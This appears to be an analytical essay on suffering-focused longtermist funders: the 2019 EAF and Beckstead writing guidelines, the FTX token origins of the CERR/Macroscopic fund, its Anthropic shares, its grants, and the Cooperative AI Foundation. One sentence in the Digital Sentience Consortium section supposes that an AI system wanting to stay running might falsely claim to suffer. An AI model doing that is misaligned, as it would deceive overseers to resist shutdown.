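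He also recommended mentioning ways to improve the future other than preventing extinction, such as preventing an AI arms race and building a more inclusive and reflective culture. He advised against leaving readers with the impression that longtermism is only about extinction, or that humanity is bound to do nearly as well as possible if it survives, unless the writer was deliberately arguing for this.

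Authors were also asked to say when an argument depends on giving great value to the existence of many flourishing generations, or on expecting future lives to be good on average, because suffering-focused readers might disagree with either assumption.

What EAF wanted most was for other longtermists to discuss how to reduce astronomical harms, such as approaches to alignment designed to limit the damage if things go wrong. Beckstead put this request in bold type for that reason, and then attached three conditions:

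1. The author is comfortable with the subject and thinks that raising it could plausibly help.
2. The audience is likely to be receptive, for instance because it is advanced and open to unusual ideas.
3. The author follows EAF's guidelines.

A symmetric longtermist who wrote about s-risks therefore also accepted EAF's cautions. The conditions also left the decision to authors, who might find the subject uncomfortable or think their readers unready for it. A beginner's introduction to longtermism would often not meet the second condition, but Beckstead still wanted such texts to make clear that survival does not guarantee a good future.

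Beckstead was as concerned as EAF about naive consequentialism. He warned that talk of cosmic stakes could encourage people to do direct harm or damage effective altruism's reputation, and he recommended citing work on moral uncertainty, moral trade and the unilateralist's curse. He listed four texts on s-risks for authors to read, and suggested that anyone writing a foundational work on longtermism ask someone like Jonas Vollmer or Lukas Gloor of EAF for comments.

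Beckstead too wanted authors to put truth ahead of cooperation when the two conflicted. He said they should not treat ideas as more plausible than they find them, discuss hypotheses they consider too implausible, support proposals they think unpromising, or cite work that does not merit it.

Five organizations endorsed the guidelines: Open Philanthropy, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Center for Applied Rationality and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. So did Bostrom, MacAskill, Ord and Shulman as individuals. EAF had also hoped to reach two institutes at Oxford University, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute, but neither endorsed them. In a message to Simon Knutsson, Stefan Torges of EAF said the Global Priorities Institute had reservations connected with its academic position.

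Both documents contain a nearly identical passage stating that people who commit or advocate severe violence that plainly violates common-sense ethics are not welcome in effective altruism, whatever good they hope to achieve. In Beckstead's test cases, the rule covers robbing a bank at gunpoint to fund a noble cause, but not stealing a laptop for the same purpose, because the theft involves no violence. It also doesn't cover an animal activist who badly injures a guard in self-defence, because people might disagree about whether she did wrong. Beckstead stressed that many acts the rule doesn't cover are still wrong.

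### Was the exchange even?

| | EAF's guidelines | Beckstead's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Intended authors | People who write about the long-term future from a suffering-focused perspective | Organizations and people who write about longtermism and existential risks |
| Main request | Discuss practical ways to reduce s-risks and avoid saying how the future could be bad overall | Acknowledge that the future could be very bad even without extinction |
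| Authors' own moral assumptions | Give some of the best arguments against them | Point out those that suffering-focused readers may reject |
| Works that support the other side's priorities | Consider citing them | Read them |
| Ways to reduce s-risks | Write about these by preference | Write about these if three conditions hold |
| Conflict with truth | Honesty wins | Truth wins, and authors need not cite work they think poor |
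| Endorsers | None listed | Five organizations and four individuals |

The two sides wrote similar rules on truth and violence, and both promoted moral uncertainty. They differed most over what an author should leave out. EAF and Beckstead both saw a danger that a reader might do something terrible in the name of a grand theory of the future. Beckstead recommended adding references that counter extremism. EAF did too, but also asked its authors to say less about one of their central beliefs. Nobody asked symmetric longtermists to say less about how valuable the future could be. One could defend this difference by arguing that a violent pessimist might try to kill everyone, while a violent optimist would at least want humanity to survive.

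A commenter on the Effective Altruism Foundation's plans for 2020 saw the new strategy as a setback for promoting suffering-focused ethics and doubted that the trade was fair. The foundation received money and more discussion of s-risks, which people with symmetric views should consider astronomically bad anyway. In exchange, suffering-focused authors had to emphasize moral uncertainty and cite arguments against their own views. The commenter granted that the deal might still be a big win for s-risk work, including in hiring and fundraising.

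The texts largely support the objection. On a symmetric view, preventing a future full of suffering is already worthwhile, so writers following Beckstead's guidelines could mention that aim without weakening anything they believed. In Ord's terms, much of what Beckstead requested was part of a local alliance, not a moral trade. The commenter asked whether Beckstead's guidelines covered negative utilitarianism, the Asymmetry about creating lives, or moral uncertainty in population ethics. The July version used the general term "suffering-focused ethics" but named none of these views, and its suggested references on moral uncertainty left out the Greaves and Ord paper on population ethics that EAF recommended to its own side.

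Still, Beckstead's request that authors point out their assumptions was more significant than the objection suggests. If an author admits that a case for preventing extinction depends on valuing the creation of many happy generations, readers can see which assumption they could reject. This is a concession, though a smaller one than citing the opposing arguments. Prominent symmetric longtermists also had far more readers than EAF's authors, so a paragraph on s-risks in a popular book might do more to reduce s-risks than an essay by someone in EAF's network.

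Vollmer, then one of EAF's two executive directors, replied to the commenter that the guidelines were fairly similar. Both sides asked authors to mention moral uncertainty and arguments important to the other side while representing their own views honestly. He thought nuanced arguments would persuade more effective altruists of suffering-focused ethics anyway. Most feedback from community members had been positive, and EAF would review the guidelines and adjust them or, in the worst case, discontinue them. The commenter agreed with these points and accepted that the arrangement might be fair, but still thought the two sides dealt with each other's concerns differently.

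The commenter then asked whether the guidelines would discourage someone from arguing, openly and politely, that other causes matter more than preventing extinction, or from advocating voluntary human extinction. Vollmer replied briefly that the first seemed fine and that the second might inspire riskier content, depending on the framing. He lacked the time to explain further in public. The limits for writers in EAF's network therefore depended partly on the judgment of its managers, whom EAF invited them to consult privately.

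### The charge of suppressing ideas

On 18 July 2019, Torges sent both guidelines to Simon Knutsson, a doctoral student in philosophy at Stockholm University who had worked as a researcher at EAF's Foundational Research Institute (FRI). Knutsson objected to them, and at the end of the month he proposed that FRI remove him from its website, which it did. In October, he published an essay that accused people in effective altruism of suppressing ideas behind the scenes (Knutsson 2019). The grant and the guidelines were perhaps its most important example.

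Knutsson thought it improper for a funder and a grantee to coordinate privately on which moral views people should write about. A journal had just accepted his paper *The World Destruction Argument*. Philosophers often object that negative utilitarianism would recommend destroying the world to end suffering. Knutsson argues that classical utilitarianism faces a similar objection, since it would recommend killing everyone and replacing them with happier beings if that maximized well-being. Beckstead is sympathetic to the kind of views Knutsson was criticizing, and EAF was now urging people to cite Beckstead's dissertation as a counterweight to views like Knutsson's.

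Knutsson quoted the message that came with the guidelines. Torges was excited about a "coordinated effort" although it meant that "we will promote future pessimism and s-risks to a lesser extent". In return, EAF had been able to comment on material by 80,000 Hours and on a forthcoming book by Ord. Beckstead had also invited people to the retreat that EAF hosted in May. Torges expected both sides to benefit.

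A week later, according to Knutsson, Torges asked whether he had considered changing the title or abstract of his paper, and offered to help. Knutsson refused, and Torges let the matter drop. In September someone asked on the EA Forum about replacing people with happier beings and quoted Knutsson's paper. Vollmer told Knutsson he had spoken to the poster beforehand and might have discouraged the post if it had used a "world destruction" framing. Torges also contacted a philosophy professor due to give a seminar arguing that it is not unreasonable to believe extinction would be good overall. Knutsson did not know what Torges had said to the professor, and thought a warning about extremists would have been fine.

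Knutsson understood the guidelines to be binding on people whom EAF employed or funded. He also wrote that EAF had told him, in essence, that he could probably get funding in future if he followed them. For an academic, this is the most serious part of his account, because it would tie funding to an otherwise voluntary request. But he did not quote the offer, so it is hard to know whether anyone stated it as a condition or only mentioned that funds were available to people who worked in the way EAF recommended.

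Knutsson doubted that the fear of extremists was the whole explanation. He argued that Beckstead, MacAskill, Ord and Bostrom had done a lot to promote consequentialist views, which can also appear to justify killing. He suspected that the four particularly feared killing that would prevent a vast future population. He suggested that Beckstead might also have seen the grant as a chance to weaken competing moral views. Knutsson offered these as possible motives and did not accuse anyone at EAF of malice.

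EAF's stated fear is plausible even without any such motive. Someone who believes that the future is worse than nothing and that the end justifies the means might consider mass murder, and a writer can easily lower this risk by changing a title or adding a paragraph. People can believe that the end justifies violence whatever they think of population ethics. Knutsson reported that some readers found his points weak or thought he had behaved badly by publishing. Others called what he described corrupt or "totally unacceptable". He had also published private correspondence and written about people without first asking them for comment. He conceded that this was a fair objection, and he corrected an unrelated claim in the essay that came from misreading a message.

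The defence fits EAF's advice against praising extinction or describing ways to cause it. It fits less well with the advice to avoid saying that the future could be bad overall, or with framing present-day suffering in terms of quality of life, since few readers of an essay about quality of life would think of destroying the world. Those recommendations make more sense as courtesies to other longtermists or as ways to win allies, which EAF openly gave as further reasons for the guidelines.

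### Did the grant depend on the guidelines?

Knutsson gathered from a conversation with an EAF manager that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant if EAF had not written its guidelines. He then asked both organizations about this. On 31 October 2019 he asked Open Philanthropy whether the grant had been explicitly or implicitly conditional on the guidelines, and whether Beckstead had influenced their content. In a second email he asked whether it had ever privately required or encouraged a grantee not to write favourably about the idea that the future will be bad. A communications officer replied twice, but Knutsson (2019) reported that the only substantial point in either reply was that Open Philanthropy had nothing to add beyond the grant page.

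Knutsson wrote to Torges on 2 November to ask whether Beckstead had requested the guidelines, edited them, or wanted EAF to recommend his own dissertation. He also asked whether anyone at Open Philanthropy had suggested that a grant would be more likely or larger if EAF wrote the guidelines. Torges said that he could not share further information and, after a follow-up, that EAF was not interested in engaging with Knutsson on the issue (Knutsson, 2019). Knutsson published his own messages but only summarized the replies, because neither correspondent had given permission to share them. In January 2020 he contacted Beckstead directly, and by the end of the month he had seen no answer.

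Some of his questions have partial answers in the documents. Vollmer and colleagues credit Beckstead with the examples in the passage on violence in the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) guidelines. EAF wrote in December 2019 that it had worked with him to develop both sets of guidelines. It also saw a connection between its guidelines and the money, since it expected them to raise major funders' interest in s-risks and gave the Open Philanthropy grant as an example. Open Philanthropy said on the grant page that it worried about careless communication and wanted grantees to emphasize shared objectives.

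None of this shows that Open Philanthropy made the guidelines a condition of the grant. A funder worried about how a charity communicated would naturally think better of it once it adopted a careful policy, even if nobody had demanded one. EAF may also have written the guidelines partly in the hope of a grant that nobody had promised. Knutsson's conversation is consistent with each of these possibilities. The refusals to answer do not settle the question either, although if there had been no condition, a plain denial would have been easy, and both organizations publicly claimed to value openness.

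It is also not known whether Beckstead asked EAF to recommend his dissertation. It would have been an obvious choice in any case, because it was among the most prominent defences of the view that EAF wanted its authors to acknowledge. Knutsson also suspected that EAF had softened its guidelines between July and September in response to his criticism. He could not compare the two versions because he no longer had access to the July one and EAF would not give him a copy.

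### Publication and the 2021 extension

Both guidelines began as private documents. Readers had to ask EAF before sharing its version, and Beckstead did not intend his for publication. In December 2019, two months after Knutsson's essay, EAF made its guidelines public because some community members had suggested that they should be transparent.

The Effective Altruism Foundation listed the matter among its mistakes of the year, saying it should have published the full text sooner and sought feedback more systematically. The lack of systematic feedback had left some people in its network dissatisfied. It also slightly weakens Vollmer's assurance that most of the feedback had been positive, since an organization that collects opinions unsystematically may hear mainly from people who agree with it.

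EAF planned to reassess the benefits and drawbacks at the end of 2020. By then it had become the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which postponed the review until 2021. It then talked to staff at Open Philanthropy and extended its commitment until at least the end of 2022 (Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*). CLR said it had put fewer resources into the reassessment than it would have liked and planned a more thorough one for 2022.

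CLR summarized its obligations in almost the same words EAF had used in December 2019. Both said that authors should discuss pessimistic views in a nuanced way, consider highlighting moral cooperation and uncertainty, focus more on practical questions if possible, and anticipate misunderstandings. Neither summary includes the guidelines' advice to avoid saying how the future could be bad overall. CLR also restated what Beckstead had recommended to other longtermists, but it reported extending only its own commitment, so it is unclear whether those who endorsed his guidelines renewed theirs.

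That CLR consulted Open Philanthropy suggests it saw the commitment as something it owed them and not simply as a house style. But the extension is also some evidence that CLR didn't follow the guidelines only for the money, since the new term ran well beyond the grant's two years and CLR's finances now depended mainly on a different funder, the Center for Emerging Risk Research. CLR may still have hoped for more from Open Philanthropy. It also had its own reasons for caution, since it thought that drawing attention to s-risks could be harmful and left much of its research unpublished.

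In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022*, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) reported that the community of people working on s-risks was growing only modestly, and that its outreach tools were limited because it was careful in how it communicated. It planned to look into talks, podcasts and online content for effective altruists, and expected growth to stagnate without them. It is unclear whether CLR carried out the fuller reassessment, or renewed its commitment to the guidelines after 2022.

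## Where did Macroscopic's money come from, and what has it paid for?

By 2021 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) depended mainly on one funder, the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), now Macroscopic Ventures. CERR's early wealth seems to have come mostly from FTT, a digital coin issued by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. CERR also bought shares in the AI company Anthropic. In 2026 Macroscopic planned to give and invest up to $100 million, far more than CLR has ever had available to spend.

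### An association in Basel

Ruairi Donnelly, an early FTX employee, co-founded the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR) in 2019. The fund changed its name to Polaris Ventures in July 2022 and to Macroscopic around 2025. A machine-written abstract of *Center for Emerging Risk Research* (2021), a page on the Swiss company-data site business-monitor.ch, describes CERR as an association based in Basel. Its stated purpose was to study technological risks and promote ways of preventing them, as cost-effectively as possible, through research, fundraising and grants.

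The fund is an association under Swiss law, though newspapers have called it a foundation. An association belongs to its members, who can change its aims more easily than a foundation's board can, because a foundation's money is bound to a purpose and the state supervises how the board uses it. Donors who want the fund to still be working to reduce suffering in 20 years therefore have to trust the people who run it.

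Daniel Kestenholz is Macroscopic's chief operating officer. Jesse Clifton, CLR's former director, joined to lead the animal welfare grants. By 2026 the team had 14 members, most or all of whom worked remotely.

### A salary paid in tokens

The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Former FTX Executive's Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices* summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* investigation into how the fund got its money. According to the summary, Donnelly was one of the first employees of Alameda Research, Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm, and became chief of staff of Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, when it launched in 2019. FTX let early employees buy FTT tokens for 5 cents each, weeks before public trading opened at $1.

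Donnelly asked FTX to pay $562,000 of his salary in FTT, which came to about 11.2 million tokens. At the opening price they were worth $11.2 million, 20 times what they had cost him. FTX sent them to the charity at his request. The charity made millions of dollars by selling tokens in 2019 and 2020, while Donnelly still worked at FTX.

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and in 2023 a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of defrauding its customers. Donnelly's lawyer, Jason Halperin, said that his client had done nothing wrong and that nobody had accused him of misconduct. In Mintz's *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Employee Token Prices*, a notice from Halperin's law firm, he insisted that the tokens "were not FTX's funds", because they stood in for wages that FTX owed Donnelly. (The two versions of the headline differ in one word, "insider" in ABI's and "employee"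 in the law firm's.)

Whose money it was matters in a bankruptcy because administrators can sometimes recover gifts that a failed company made in the years before it collapsed. They have a much weaker claim to pay that an employee earned and then gave away. ABI reported that the charity's financial statements recorded the tokens as a grant that FTX sent at Donnelly's request, so it is slightly open to dispute whether the gift came from him or from FTX.

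Even if the tokens were ordinary pay, most of the profit came from members of the public who trusted FTX enough to buy FTT at many times the employee price. None of these accounts suggests that Donnelly or the charity took part in the fraud, but some donors and grantees might be uneasy about money made this way.

How much the charity made is less certain. CryptoPotato, a cryptocurrency news site, repeated the *Journal*'s report, based on unnamed sources, that most of Polaris's wealth came from Donnelly's tokens. CryptoSlate's *Former FTX exec's charity seeks to claw back $30M in funds* put the total at $150 million, of which $30 million was frozen in an FTX account. It also reported that the tokens sold for $1 in 2019 and 2020. These figures cannot both be right, because 11.2 million tokens at $1 would bring in only $11.2 million, and making $150 million would require an average price of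 more than $13. Both sites relied on the same newspaper article, so they are not independent sources.

CryptoSlate reported that Polaris filed a motion to release the frozen money. ABI wrote only that the charity was trying to get "a bit more" out of the account. Neither site reported how the court ruled.

### What the fund was worth

The history of the fund's entry on the Effective Altruism Forum's user-edited wiki contains four estimates of the fund's wealth. The editors took the earliest from a CLR post of December 2020. They also cited a transparency page that CERR published in 2021, which probably supplied the figures for that year. The last column divides each estimate by the 11.24 million tokens that $562,000 would buy at 5 cents each. The result is the token price that each estimate would imply if the fund had kept all those tokens and owned nothing else.

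| Date | Estimated wealth | Implied value per token |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 | $45 million | $4 |
| May 2021 | $350 million | $31 |
| September 2021 | $550 million, mostly illiquid | $49 |
| July 2022 | $200 million | $18 |

The fund's wealth grew about twelvefold in less than a year, which suggests a soaring asset price rather than new donations. FTT's price did soar in that period, peaking at more than $80 in September 2021. That is well above the implied $49, so the fund had probably sold many of its tokens by then. A large block of a thinly traded coin would count as an illiquid asset, because the owner could not sell it quickly at the quoted price. Shares in private companies would also count, but CERR could hardly have made hundreds of millions of dollars on Anthropic by September 2021, since the company had raised only $124 million that May.

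None of the editors explained the fall to $200 million. Grants cannot account for it, because the two largest known commitments of 2021 came to $18 million. The most likely cause is the drop in the price of FTT, which, like much of the cryptocurrency market, had lost more than half its peak value by July 2022. The 2021 figures are for equity (assets minus debts), but the 2022 figure is for assets, so if the fund had debts in 2022, its equity fell by more than the table suggests.

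The collapse of FTX cannot explain the fall either, because it came four months later. The collapse made FTT nearly worthless, so the fund would have lost nearly all the value of any FTT it still held, as well as access to its account at the exchange. The $200 million estimate predates this shock, the fund's biggest, so today's endowment could be much larger or smaller.

### How the fund describes its aims

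The oldest version of the Effective Altruism Forum entry, from 2021, describes CERR as researching how to improve "the quality of life of future generations". The phrase on business-monitor.ch is almost identical, so the wording probably came from CERR. CERR made grants in AI, decision theory, game theory, population ethics, peace and conflict studies, and cause prioritization, the study of which problems deserve resources first.

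A symmetric donor could readily accept "quality of life", though it leaves out how many people will live, which they also care about. The phrase covers only how well future generations will fare, assuming there will be some. That makes it easier for suffering-focused donors to accept, since many of them see no great value in adding happy people. Those with the strictest views would agree only in part, because they don't think it matters whether a contented life becomes a blissful one.

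By April 2026 the EA Forum entry had replaced "quality of life" with the fund's three present aims, which concern conflict, the misuse of AI and AI welfare. Suffering-focused and other longtermists can accept all three, though people with strict suffering-focused views have reservations about preventing extinction and creating happy digital minds. To counter misuse, the entry lists compute governance, meaning control over who can use large numbers of advanced chips, and information security, which makes AI models harder to steal.

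Macroscopic Ventures' 2026 job advert, *Operations Manager, Finance and Compliance*, also lists animal welfare among the fund's areas. Suffering-focused and other longtermists both think animals matter, but longtermists who worry mainly about extinction would usually give their own money elsewhere. Of the fund's stated areas, animal welfare looks most like the older priorities of the Effective Altruism Foundation.

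Macroscopic was more open about its values with job applicants. An earlier advert, *Operations Manager*, asked for "alignment with our values: suffering-focused ethics and longtermism". The job was to manage grants, pay invoices and look after the computers, so the values evidently mattered even in roles with little say over strategy. The advert ends by describing the fund more gently, as supporting people who want a future "guided by reason and compassion for all".

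Macroscopic's public aims don't contradict the private values, which it disclosed in an advert anyone could read. But a grantee who knew only the aims could mistake the fund for an ordinary longtermist one. This matters when those values and ordinary longtermism favor different projects, for example when Macroscopic has to choose between a project that makes survival more likely and one that makes the worst futures less likely.

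### The grants

Macroscopic's known grants fall far short of its total spending. The table includes commitments that may run over many years.

| Date | Recipient or total | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Cooperative AI Foundation | $15 million commitment |
| September 2021 | Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, Carnegie Mellon University | $3 million commitment |
| By May 2024 | Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program, New York University (NYU) | Not published in the EA Forum entry |
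| 2024 | All grants | About $10 million, unconfirmed |
| 2025 | Grants and investments together | $30 million |
| 2026 | Grants and investments together | Up to $100 million planned |

The Carnegie Mellon lab, led by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, works on a version of game theory suited to advanced AI agents. Ordinary game theory mostly assumes players who cannot read one another's minds. AI agents might be able to inspect each other's code or meet copies of themselves, which could allow new kinds of cooperation. In its *Announcements*, the Cooperative AI Foundation promised the lab $500,000 as its first major grant, on top of CERR's $3 million. CERR had also provided the commitment behind the foundation, so most or all of the $3.5 million probably came from the same source.

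NYU's Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program studies the minds and moral status of nonhumans, including AI systems. In May 2024 it announced a $6 million endowment. The EA Forum entry lists the program as a past grantee and includes the announcement, but does not give Macroscopic's share of the endowment. Endowments are unusual in such a young field. The program can spend the returns for decades, even if its funders' priorities change.

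CLR and the Institute for Law and AI, which studies how law should deal with advanced AI, are also past grantees. Granted AI, a commercial search engine for grants, also lists NYU's center for research on consciousness, Rethink Priorities, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and Eleos AI, a nonprofit that works on AI welfare. Granted AI is the only source for the $10 million in 2024. It copies details from elsewhere and seems to contain at least one mistake, since it describes the planned $100 million as grants alone.

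The figure for 2025 has a similar problem. The EA Forum entry puts grants that year at about $30 million, but Macroscopic Ventures told job applicants that it had allocated $30 million to grants and "impact investing" combined. Unless the fund spent more than it had planned, grants came to less than $30 million. Impact investments differ from grants because they buy shares in companies that the fund hopes will do good, and the money may come back with a profit.

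Most of Macroscopic's recipients work on AI policy, cooperation between AI systems, or the moral status of digital minds, and longtermists who give happiness and suffering equal weight could have funded them too. CLR, whose stated focus is s-risks, is the clearest exception.

### The Anthropic shares

On 28 May 2021 Anthropic announced its first large investment round, a Series A of $124 million. The company planned to spend the money on computationally intensive research into large AI systems that people can steer and understand (Anthropic, 2021). Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on existential risk, led the round. CERR and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main backer, also took part, according to the Effective Altruism Forum. The round made Moskovitz and CERR, the leading suffering-focused fund, shareholders in the same company two years after Open Philanthropy had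 paid the Effective Altruism Foundation to emphasize shared objectives.

Anthropic's $580 million Series B followed in 2022, led by Bankman-Fried. Besides CERR and Tallinn, the investors Anthropic named included Caroline Ellison, who helped run Alameda, and Nishad Singh, a senior engineer at FTX. CERR's co-founder had worked for both Alameda and FTX, so CERR was well placed to hear about the deal.

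It is not publicly known how much CERR invested or whether it still owns the shares. The EA Forum entry lists them under past investments, which could mean that the fund bought them in the past or that it has since sold them. The shares may explain how Macroscopic can spend so much now. A fund with $200 million would run out in two years if it spent $100 million a year, yet Macroscopic Ventures said in its advert that it expected to deploy "significantly more capital" in the years ahead. Either new donors have joined or its assets have grown a great deal, and early shares in Anthropic would have risen enormously in value. Macroscopic also warned applicants of "novel regulatory questions around AI-related investments".

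If the fund still holds the shares, it has a conflict of interest. It pays for research on AI governance, and some of the rules its grantees recommend could cost Anthropic money. It also pays for research on whether AI systems can suffer. If researchers concluded that they can, Anthropic might have to limit how it trains and uses its models. Eleos AI assessed the welfare of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 before the model's release in 2025. If Granted AI is right that Macroscopic has supported Eleos, then a part-owner of Anthropic helped fund the assessor. There is no evidence that this changed any finding, and the fund's profits would go to charity. But a grantee who hopes for more money might hesitate to publish critical findings, even if nobody at the fund would mind.

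One argument for the investment is that it is worth the most when money is needed most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that a dollar does three times as much good if it is fast. Shares in an AI company will be worth $200 million if progress is fast and $20 million if it is slow, while a safe investment will be worth $110 million either way. Both have an expected value of $110 million, but the shares do an expected 310 units of good (0.5 × 200 × 3 + 0.5 × 20), compared with 220 for the safe investment.

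The calculation leaves out what the company does with the money. Unlike money spent on existing shares on a stock exchange, the Series A and B money went directly to Anthropic, which used it to build more powerful systems. Symmetric longtermists can count this as a further benefit if they think Anthropic makes AI safer than its rivals would. Suffering-focused donors have more reason to hesitate if they share DiGiovanni's doubt that alignment is reliably good on balance. They could still favor the investment for the money it would bring, or because they expected Anthropic to take AI welfare seriously.

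A fund in this position can reduce the conflict by publishing the size of its holding and by letting people with no stake in the company decide on grants that affect it. It could also sell the holding, but it would then lose the hedge.

### The Digital Sentience Consortium

In 2025 Macroscopic joined Longview Philanthropy and The Navigation Fund in a consortium to pay for work on whether AI systems could be sentient and how people should treat them. Longview, which advises large donors, hosted the consortium, and Longview economist Zach Freitas-Groff handled the applications.

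The consortium issued three calls, all open until 9 July 2025:

- Research fellowships offered a salary, travel and research costs, and help with access to large amounts of computing power. They were for people with a doctorate or similar experience in computer science, neuroscience or another technical field, and the consortium was willing to consider legal scholars and social scientists.
- Career transition fellowships offered a living stipend to people who wanted to spend a few months moving into the field, such as graduate students, AI researchers or founders of nonprofits.
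- A request for proposals covered everything else, including new organizations, new programs at existing ones and applied academic work.

Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* identified the shortage of people as the main obstacle. It proposed conferences, mentoring schemes modelled on those that train AI safety researchers, and an organization to support independent researchers. Longview might also give new groups some free administrative help.

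The funders thought there should be at least ten times as much research on which features are associated with sentience and which AI systems have them. One approach compares the structure of an AI system with what philosophical theories of consciousness require. Another looks for evidence that does not depend on choosing a theory, for example by testing whether a model can report accurately on its own internal states. Asking a model whether it has feelings isn't enough, because language models learn from human writing and can describe feelings convincingly whether or not they have any.

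They thought it was urgent to find out what would make a conscious system's experiences good or bad. This is the central question for suffering-focused donors, who would have little reason to worry about a conscious system that never felt anything unpleasant. Symmetric donors need the answer too, and would be just as interested in what makes the experiences good.

The call also invited work on how political systems might respond to AI systems with preferences. Its suggestions included negotiation between humans and AI, citizens' assemblies, commitments to act if certain evidence appears, and economic or political rights. The funders wanted AI companies to build models that consider the interests of sentient beings and whose own existence, if they are sentient, is positive. Anthropic was an obvious example of such a company, since 22 of the 123 pages of its report on the Claude 4 models discuss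 whether they might deserve moral consideration. The last area was communication, including studying public attitudes and finding experts people would trust.

Proposals needed to be only two to five paragraphs long, with a budget and a short account of what the applicants would do without the money. That account helps a funder avoid paying for work that would have happened anyway. The ideal applicant would also understand how digital sentience interacts with existential risk from AI. People who believe a dangerous system can suffer may be reluctant to shut it down, and a system that wanted to stay running would have a reason to claim that it suffers. But people who dismiss every such claim as a trick might ignore real suffering on a huge scale.

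The three funders explained their motives together, so the differences between them have to be inferred from their other work. Longview Philanthropy's *Consortium for Digital Sentience Research and Applied Work* states the shared hope that digital beings, "if they exist, flourish rather than suffer". Suffering-focused and other longtermists can both accept this, because "if they exist" leaves open whether anyone should create them.

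Macroscopic's interest follows from its values, since the worst case is a future with vast numbers of suffering digital minds. Freitas-Groff gave reasons that a symmetric longtermist could share: few people worked on the subject, society might soon create many systems whose nature it did not understand, and early decisions about them could last a long time. He most favored projects that looked good from many worldviews. The Navigation Fund's wide range of causes suggests that a funder needs neither longtermism nor suffering-focused ethics to support this work. It might simply think it wrong to mistreat any being that can feel.

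All three wanted sensible work more than advocacy for a particular view, given how uncertain the field was. This resembles the careful approach of the 2019 guidelines, but the funders asked for it from everyone, whatever their moral view.

Longview's pages on the consortium do not list its total budget or the people and groups it funded, so it is hard to tell from them whether the calls brought new researchers into the field or mostly supported the few dozen already working in it full-time.

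## Why was the Cooperative AI Foundation presented as a project for everyone?

In 2021 Macroscopic, then called the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), promised $15 million to set up the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), which funds research on cooperative AI. This is Macroscopic's largest known commitment to a single recipient. CAIF's mission statement does not mention suffering or s-risks, and the scientists who helped found it had their own reasons for wanting the research.

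### The founding

On 4 May 2021 *Nature* published *Cooperative AI*, a commentary by Allan Dafoe, founder of the Centre for the Governance of AI; Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar; Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer; and the computer scientists Yoram Bachrach, Kate Larson and Thore Graepel. They observed that self-driving cars were getting good at driving but were still poor at coordinating with other cars and with pedestrians. In the Alignment Newsletter, the DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah summarized their argument as saying that researchers should build systems that promote joint action that benefits everyone involved, instead of systems that act alone. The commentary also announced the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF).

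The Cooperative AI Foundation's launch page named five prospective trustees. Dafoe, Hadfield and Horvitz had co-written the commentary. Dario Amodei had recently co-founded Anthropic, and Ruairi Donnelly had co-founded CERR. Later that month CERR bought shares in Anthropic, so CERR was backing both Amodei's company and the charity he was about to help oversee.

All five were still trustees at the end of 2024, but the board changed a lot in 2025. Amodei resigned in March. In May Hadfield replaced Dafoe as chair, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, joined. Donnelly resigned on 6 June, and Jesse Clifton, who by then made grants for Macroscopic, joined the same day. Graepel joined in October. Horvitz has since left, and OpenCharities' *Cooperative Ai Foundation* now lists Hadfield, Dafoe, Graepel, Tang and Clifton. The funder has therefore always had one of its own people on the board,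 but never a majority. Two of the current trustees, Dafoe and Graepel, work at Google DeepMind.

### What cooperative intelligence means

Dafoe and seven co-authors had mapped the field in 2020 in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. They defined cooperative AI as research that tries to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They feared that without a precise definition, the term would blur into "aligned", "trustworthy" or "beneficial" AI. They divided the abilities needed for this cooperation, which they called cooperative intelligence, into four parts.

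In an invented example, two AI systems each run a farm that draws water from the same underground reservoir. If both pump moderately, each farm earns 3. If both pump as much as they can, the water runs low and each earns 1. If only one pumps moderately, its farm earns 0 and the other earns 4.

- **Understanding** means working out what others want, believe and are likely to do. Each system has to see that its neighbor would also rather have 3 than 1.
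- **Communication** lets one system propose a deal and the other accept it. This is harder than it sounds, because a system that plans to cheat would make the same promises as an honest one.
- **Commitment** makes the promises believable. After agreeing to pump moderately, each system could still earn 4 by cheating. If each first hands over a deposit of 2 that it loses if it cheats, cheating brings only 2, and both do better to keep the deal.
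- **Institutions** supply the rules and the enforcement. A water board could hold the deposits and read the meters for every farm in the valley, so that neighbors would not have to negotiate from scratch.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's looser definition covers the skills needed to promote cooperation between humans, machines or organizations. The foundation adds that researchers still have to define those skills fully. The loose definition lets it fund a wide range of work but makes it harder to say which proposals fall outside the field.

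### Three explanations of the same work

CAIF's stated mission is to support work that makes advanced AI better at cooperating, "for the benefit of all". In 2021 the phrase was "for the benefit of all of humanity". The shorter version could include animals and digital minds, which many suffering-focused donors would welcome, but CAIF has not explained the change, and it may have been only stylistic. CAIF calls the benefit of all its fundamental concern because some advances in the field might help some people at the expense of others.

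The mission statement covers everyone but mentions no particular danger. CAIF's longer vision statement is more balanced. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024), the trustees hoped that AI would help people overcome problems such as war and climate change, and that humanity would avoid "the worst cooperation failures involving AI". The first hope would appeal to almost anyone. The second is close to what CLR works on, though the trustees did not say what would make a failure one of the worst. They also looked forward to "a flourishing future for all", a phrase a symmetric longtermist might use.

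CERR's statement on the same launch page endorsed CAIF's mission and repeated CERR's usual phrase about the quality of life of future generations. This added a concern for the distant future, which is not part of the mission. CERR did not explain why a fund with that concern would choose cooperation between machines over, say, medicine or education, and it did not mention suffering.

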